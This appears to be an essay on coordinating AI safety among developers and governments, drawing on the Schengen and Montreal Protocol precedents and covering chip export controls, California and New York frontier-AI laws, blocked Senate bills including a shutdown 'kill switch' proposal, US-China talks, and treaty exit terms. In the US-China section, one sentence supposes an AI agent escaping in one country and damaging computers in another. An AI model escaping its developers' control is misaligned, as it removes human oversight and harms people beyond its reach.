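Suppose each developer discovers ten faults a year that the others would like to know about, and membership in a group that shares these warnings is worthwhile only for a developer that receives more than 15 a year. With two members, each receives ten warnings and loses by taking part, but with three, each receives 20 and gains. A sixth member would receive 50. Three founders are enough, and each new member makes joining more attractive to those still outside. But a coalition that slows development becomes less attractive to join as it grows, because each new member leaves more customers for an outsider to win.

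In 1985 only five of the European Community's ten members were ready to abolish border checks, so those five signed the Schengen agreement outside the Community's rules. The arrangement now has 29 members, including four countries outside the European Union.

Schengen's later history is a warning that a group formed to get around vetoes can create new ones through its entry rules. Existing members must agree unanimously before a new country can join fully. In December 2022 Austria refused to admit Romania and Bulgaria, which did not become full members until 2025.

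AI developers could avoid this by admitting any company that passes a published test, without a vote by its competitors. The standards body planned by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could publish its test before it begins work. The founders would still have the advantage of writing the first standards. That would give a reluctant developer a reason to join early, but also support the complaint that the leaders are setting terms for everyone else. The founders could partly answer this complaint by making the first standards expire after two years, so that later members could vote on their replacement.

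A coalition without the refusing party could share warnings, pay for common tests or hire one evaluator for all its members. It could limit the pace of frontier development at most until the nearest outsider caught up. It would also do nothing about an accident at a company that stayed out.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that kept making CFCs could have sold them to everyone else while benefiting from the ozone layer others were protecting. The treaty dealt with this in two ways.

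First, it had a participation threshold. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries had ratified it, and those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so no country had to worry about cutting back almost alone.

Second, members had to restrict trade with non-members. They had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members a year after the treaty took effect, and later restrictions covered exports and products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a non-member that could show it was keeping to the limits.

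An invented example shows how the two parts work together. Ten countries trade with one another, and each gains 1 from trade with each of the others. Each country's CFC cuts benefit everyone, but they cost that country 4 more than it gains from them. Without a ban on trade between members and outsiders, no country joins the agreement. With the ban, each group trades only within itself.

If six countries are already members, a seventh would gain 6 from trading with them but lose 4 by joining, for a net gain of 2. Outside, it could trade with the three other outsiders and gain 3, so it stays out. If seven are already members, an eighth would get 7 − 4 = 3 inside and only 2 outside, so it joins. Each remaining country then has more reason to join than the one before. With a threshold of eight, the ban would start only once the group was large enough that no member would gain by leaving.

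The treaty also made joining easier. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations now belongs.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from the trade ban. Chemical companies were developing affordable substitutes, and the American government had calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States many times more than it cost, even if no other country followed. A leading AI developer has no such assurance that it would benefit from slowing down alone. The ban was also easy to enforce, because a customs laboratory can detect CFCs in a refrigerator. The members considered extending it to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, and decided that this was impractical. Much of what AI produces poses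 the same problem, because a buyer of ordinary software cannot easily tell whether a model from a company outside the agreement wrote it.

Choosing a threshold for AI would also be contentious. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch knew of, and China about 15%. If a treaty took effect only once countries with two-thirds of that power had joined, it could start without China but not without the United States. If the threshold were 90%, either country could block the treaty by not joining.

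### What could make refusal expensive

Government purchasing is the simplest substitute for the trade ban. A government could, without anyone's permission, buy AI only from developers that admit outside evaluators. The weakness is that the contracts are small compared with a large company's revenue. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is about 0.1% of Meta's revenue for that year. A government could also use its purchases to punish developers for being cautious. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

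Insurers could charge more to a developer that rejected a common standard, or refuse to cover it. But AI developers, unlike nuclear operators, do not have to carry insurance, and the richest can pay for most losses themselves. Legislators would therefore have to create any insurance requirement.

Courts decide liability, and careful developers can influence those decisions without meaning to. In 1928 two American tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather forecast. Most tugs had no radio, although one company fitted them as a matter of course. In 1932 an appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that ignored an inexpensive safeguard its competitors used. Zuckerberg would find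 it hard to object to such a ruling, because he cites "significant liability" as a reason to trust each company to act alone. The case is clearly limited as a precedent for pacing, because a radio was inexpensive and protected the tug's own cargo, and the ruling came four years after the storm.

Restricting chip sales is the closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because frontier training needs many advanced chips and few companies make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that TSMC needs. The US government has the most influence over who may buy them. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship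 such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt.

A country could escape the Montreal trade ban by joining the treaty or keeping to its limits, but China cannot escape the chip controls by slowing its AI development, so the controls give it no reason to slow down. They may delay Chinese developers, but they won't push China towards joint action until Washington says what China could do to have them lifted. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but that condition depends on Nvidia's progress rather than China's conduct.

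Both standard objections have merit here. The exemption entrenches incumbents by favouring American cloud companies over local ones in five countries, though its defenders could reply that Washington can supervise American companies more easily. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thinks they are "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent has a reason to say that the policy is working. If he is right, the controls will work for several years and then lose their effect.

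China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol had no such leverage over its members.

The willing developers control none of these measures. They could try to create their own, for example by having the large cloud companies refuse to serve a holdout. But a joint refusal by competitors to deal with another company is a classic antitrust violation, and a judge would probably find it harder to excuse than a joint pause. Penalizing a refusal therefore requires a government or a court.

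### Laws that need no signature

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. A developer that signs no pledge and joins no industry body still has to obey them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which matters because some of the most dangerous work happens before release. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

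New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally voted to forbid the deployment of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban and followed California's approach.

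These laws require disclosure even from a holdout. Meta must publish its framework and report incidents even if it refuses every joint plan on the pace of development. But neither law limits how dangerous a model can be or how fast a company can develop it. Each company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its obligations by promising little. The fines are also small for a company like Meta, which takes in $1 million in less than three minutes.

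The revenue test protects small companies from most of the paperwork, which weakens the objection that the laws entrench incumbents. But a laboratory that raised billions from investors and sold nothing would also escape most of the duties, even if its models were the most capable in the world. A test based on computing power or spending would cover such a laboratory, along with a few more start-ups.

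The other common objection, that a developer will leave, is weaker than it looks because a company that moved its offices from San Francisco to Texas would still want Californian customers, and California could probably still apply its law to it. The law would not reach a developer with no American customers or staff.

### Bills that one senator stopped

A federal law could bind every developer that does business in the United States, but members of Congress can also block action. On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner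 promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections. Trump and six companies announced the White House accord on the day Cruz objected.

Two weeks earlier, a Republican bill had also been blocked. John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted to require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected on 16 September, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay.

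Paul's concern is reasonable. Unanimous consent suits uncontroversial bills, and a senator who thinks a major law is badly drafted has good reason to insist on a debate. The procedure is also easy to block, because one objection is enough. If each of 100 senators independently had only a 1% chance of objecting, a bill would pass about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

Neither objection permanently blocked a bill. The Senate can still pass a bill by simple majority through its ordinary process, although ending debate first usually takes 60 votes. That process takes time, which was scarce before the elections, and bills that have not passed by early January 2027 lapse with the old Congress. Cruz also has influence over this slower route because he chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's AI testers work.

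Cruz was open to some federal legislation, and in September he was negotiating a different bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, the negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The government could also have asked for a model to stay off the market, and a developer that disagreed could have gone to federal court. By 29 September, however, those talks had stalled too (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Warner had doubts about the bill because he thought it dealt too much with reporting incidents after they happened. At least two plans therefore needed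 a majority in the Senate, and supporters of one could hold out against the other.

A federal law might also remove some of the duties that already bind a holdout. The draft that Cruz and Klobuchar discussed would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. A House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would suspend state laws on model development for three years. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that, in return, the largest developers would face outside audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day. Those fines could reach $365 million a year, so the draft is stricter than California's law in some respects. The value of this exchange depends mostly on whether the federal government would enforce the new law as willingly as the states enforce theirs.

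Opponents of any American AI law argue that it would give China the lead. Warner responds in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* that the United States has to work with China and other countries with AI industries. The party that refuses could then be a government rather than a company.

### Two refusals in Paris

France held an international AI summit in February 2025, long before the Paris declaration of November 2026, and asked governments to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. About sixty signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused.

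The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States might have accepted a weaker text and Britain a more specific one, so no single change would have satisfied both.

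The other governments signed the statement without the United States and Britain. This had no downside, because the statement imposed no duties that depended on American or British participation. For the same reason, it achieved little. China signed in 2025 but was not among the supporters of the 2026 declaration, so a state's position on one text does not reliably predict its position on the next.

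### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have since agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping reached the agreement at a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both governments' statements, which differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

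On 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda, in which he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still described the alert channel as something they had agreed to establish.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip controls. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement went considerably further. Its scope is uncertain, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military operations. A drone that chose its own target might violate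 the first version but comply with the second.

The meeting produced less on civilian AI. Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides promised to cooperate more on AI but announced no major breakthrough. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

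The dialogue therefore covers warnings, testing and military use, but not the pace of development. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* quotes Trump explaining in September why he was reluctant to go further: "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading." A country that expects to stay ahead has less to gain from a limit on development than from an alert channel. An AI agent that escaped in one country could damage computers in the other, and an unexplained attack could look deliberate.

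### How a treaty would end

Governments that did want to limit AI would also have to decide when to lift the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this question for an imagined agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Some countries stay outside the agreement and have some ability to build frontier AI, though much less than the countries inside it.

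A cap of this kind slows progress without stopping it, because developers keep finding better data and methods. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after five years a model trained at the cap would match one that would have needed 3^5 = 243 times as much computing power at the start. Countries outside the agreement would benefit from those methods too.

Finke reviews eight earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most instead set rules for how a single dissatisfied state may leave. He then compares possible conditions for raising the cap by four standards, ranked from most to least important: how accurately the condition tracks the real danger, how much freedom it leaves each state, how easily everyone can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar with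 success.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
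| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for raising the cap, but experts do not yet agree on how to measure it. Other conditions can be abused. If incidents would keep the cap in place, someone who wanted to keep it could cause them on purpose. And if the cap could rise only after a joint project that included a particular state, that state could hold everyone else under the cap by refusing to join.

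Finke therefore recommends starting with the cap and settling the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The notice period for withdrawing from the agreement depends on the countries that stay outside it. Finke imagines one of them acquiring enough chips to train a model at the cap and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time construction finished. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.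 An outside country can therefore weaken the agreement even if it never tries to build frontier AI, because the possibility that it could gives every member a way to leave.

Members could misuse this right to withdraw. A government could let its companies build large data centres for running existing models, which the cap would allow, then give notice and start training new models in them four months later. The other members would have only those four months to prepare. The treaties in Finke's review do little to stop a member from leaving for a doubtful reason. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept that it did so lawfully.

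A longer notice period would slow such an exit, but it could also keep a cautious state from joining. Finke gives high priority to the freedom to leave for this reason, and because a state that feels trapped may break the agreement secretly. He assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips. If they could, they would depend less on trust and could accept stricter terms.

An agreement among the leading states could entrench their position, as the non-proliferation treaty did when it recognised five nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. A cap on training is fairer in one respect, since it binds the leaders most and lets others catch up. Yet the leaders would keep the models they had already built, and countries without any could reasonably ask for access to them, as developing countries obtained a fund under the Montreal Protocol. Work could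 also move to countries outside the agreement, and members could best guard against that by controlling chip sales to those countries.

After five years, the cap would lapse unless the members agreed on new conditions or an extension, so any member that wanted to race could end the cap by refusing. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the next phase if unanimity looks unlikely. If the United States and China both had to be in that group, each would keep its veto. If the others could outvote one of them, it could still claim extraordinary events and leave four months later.
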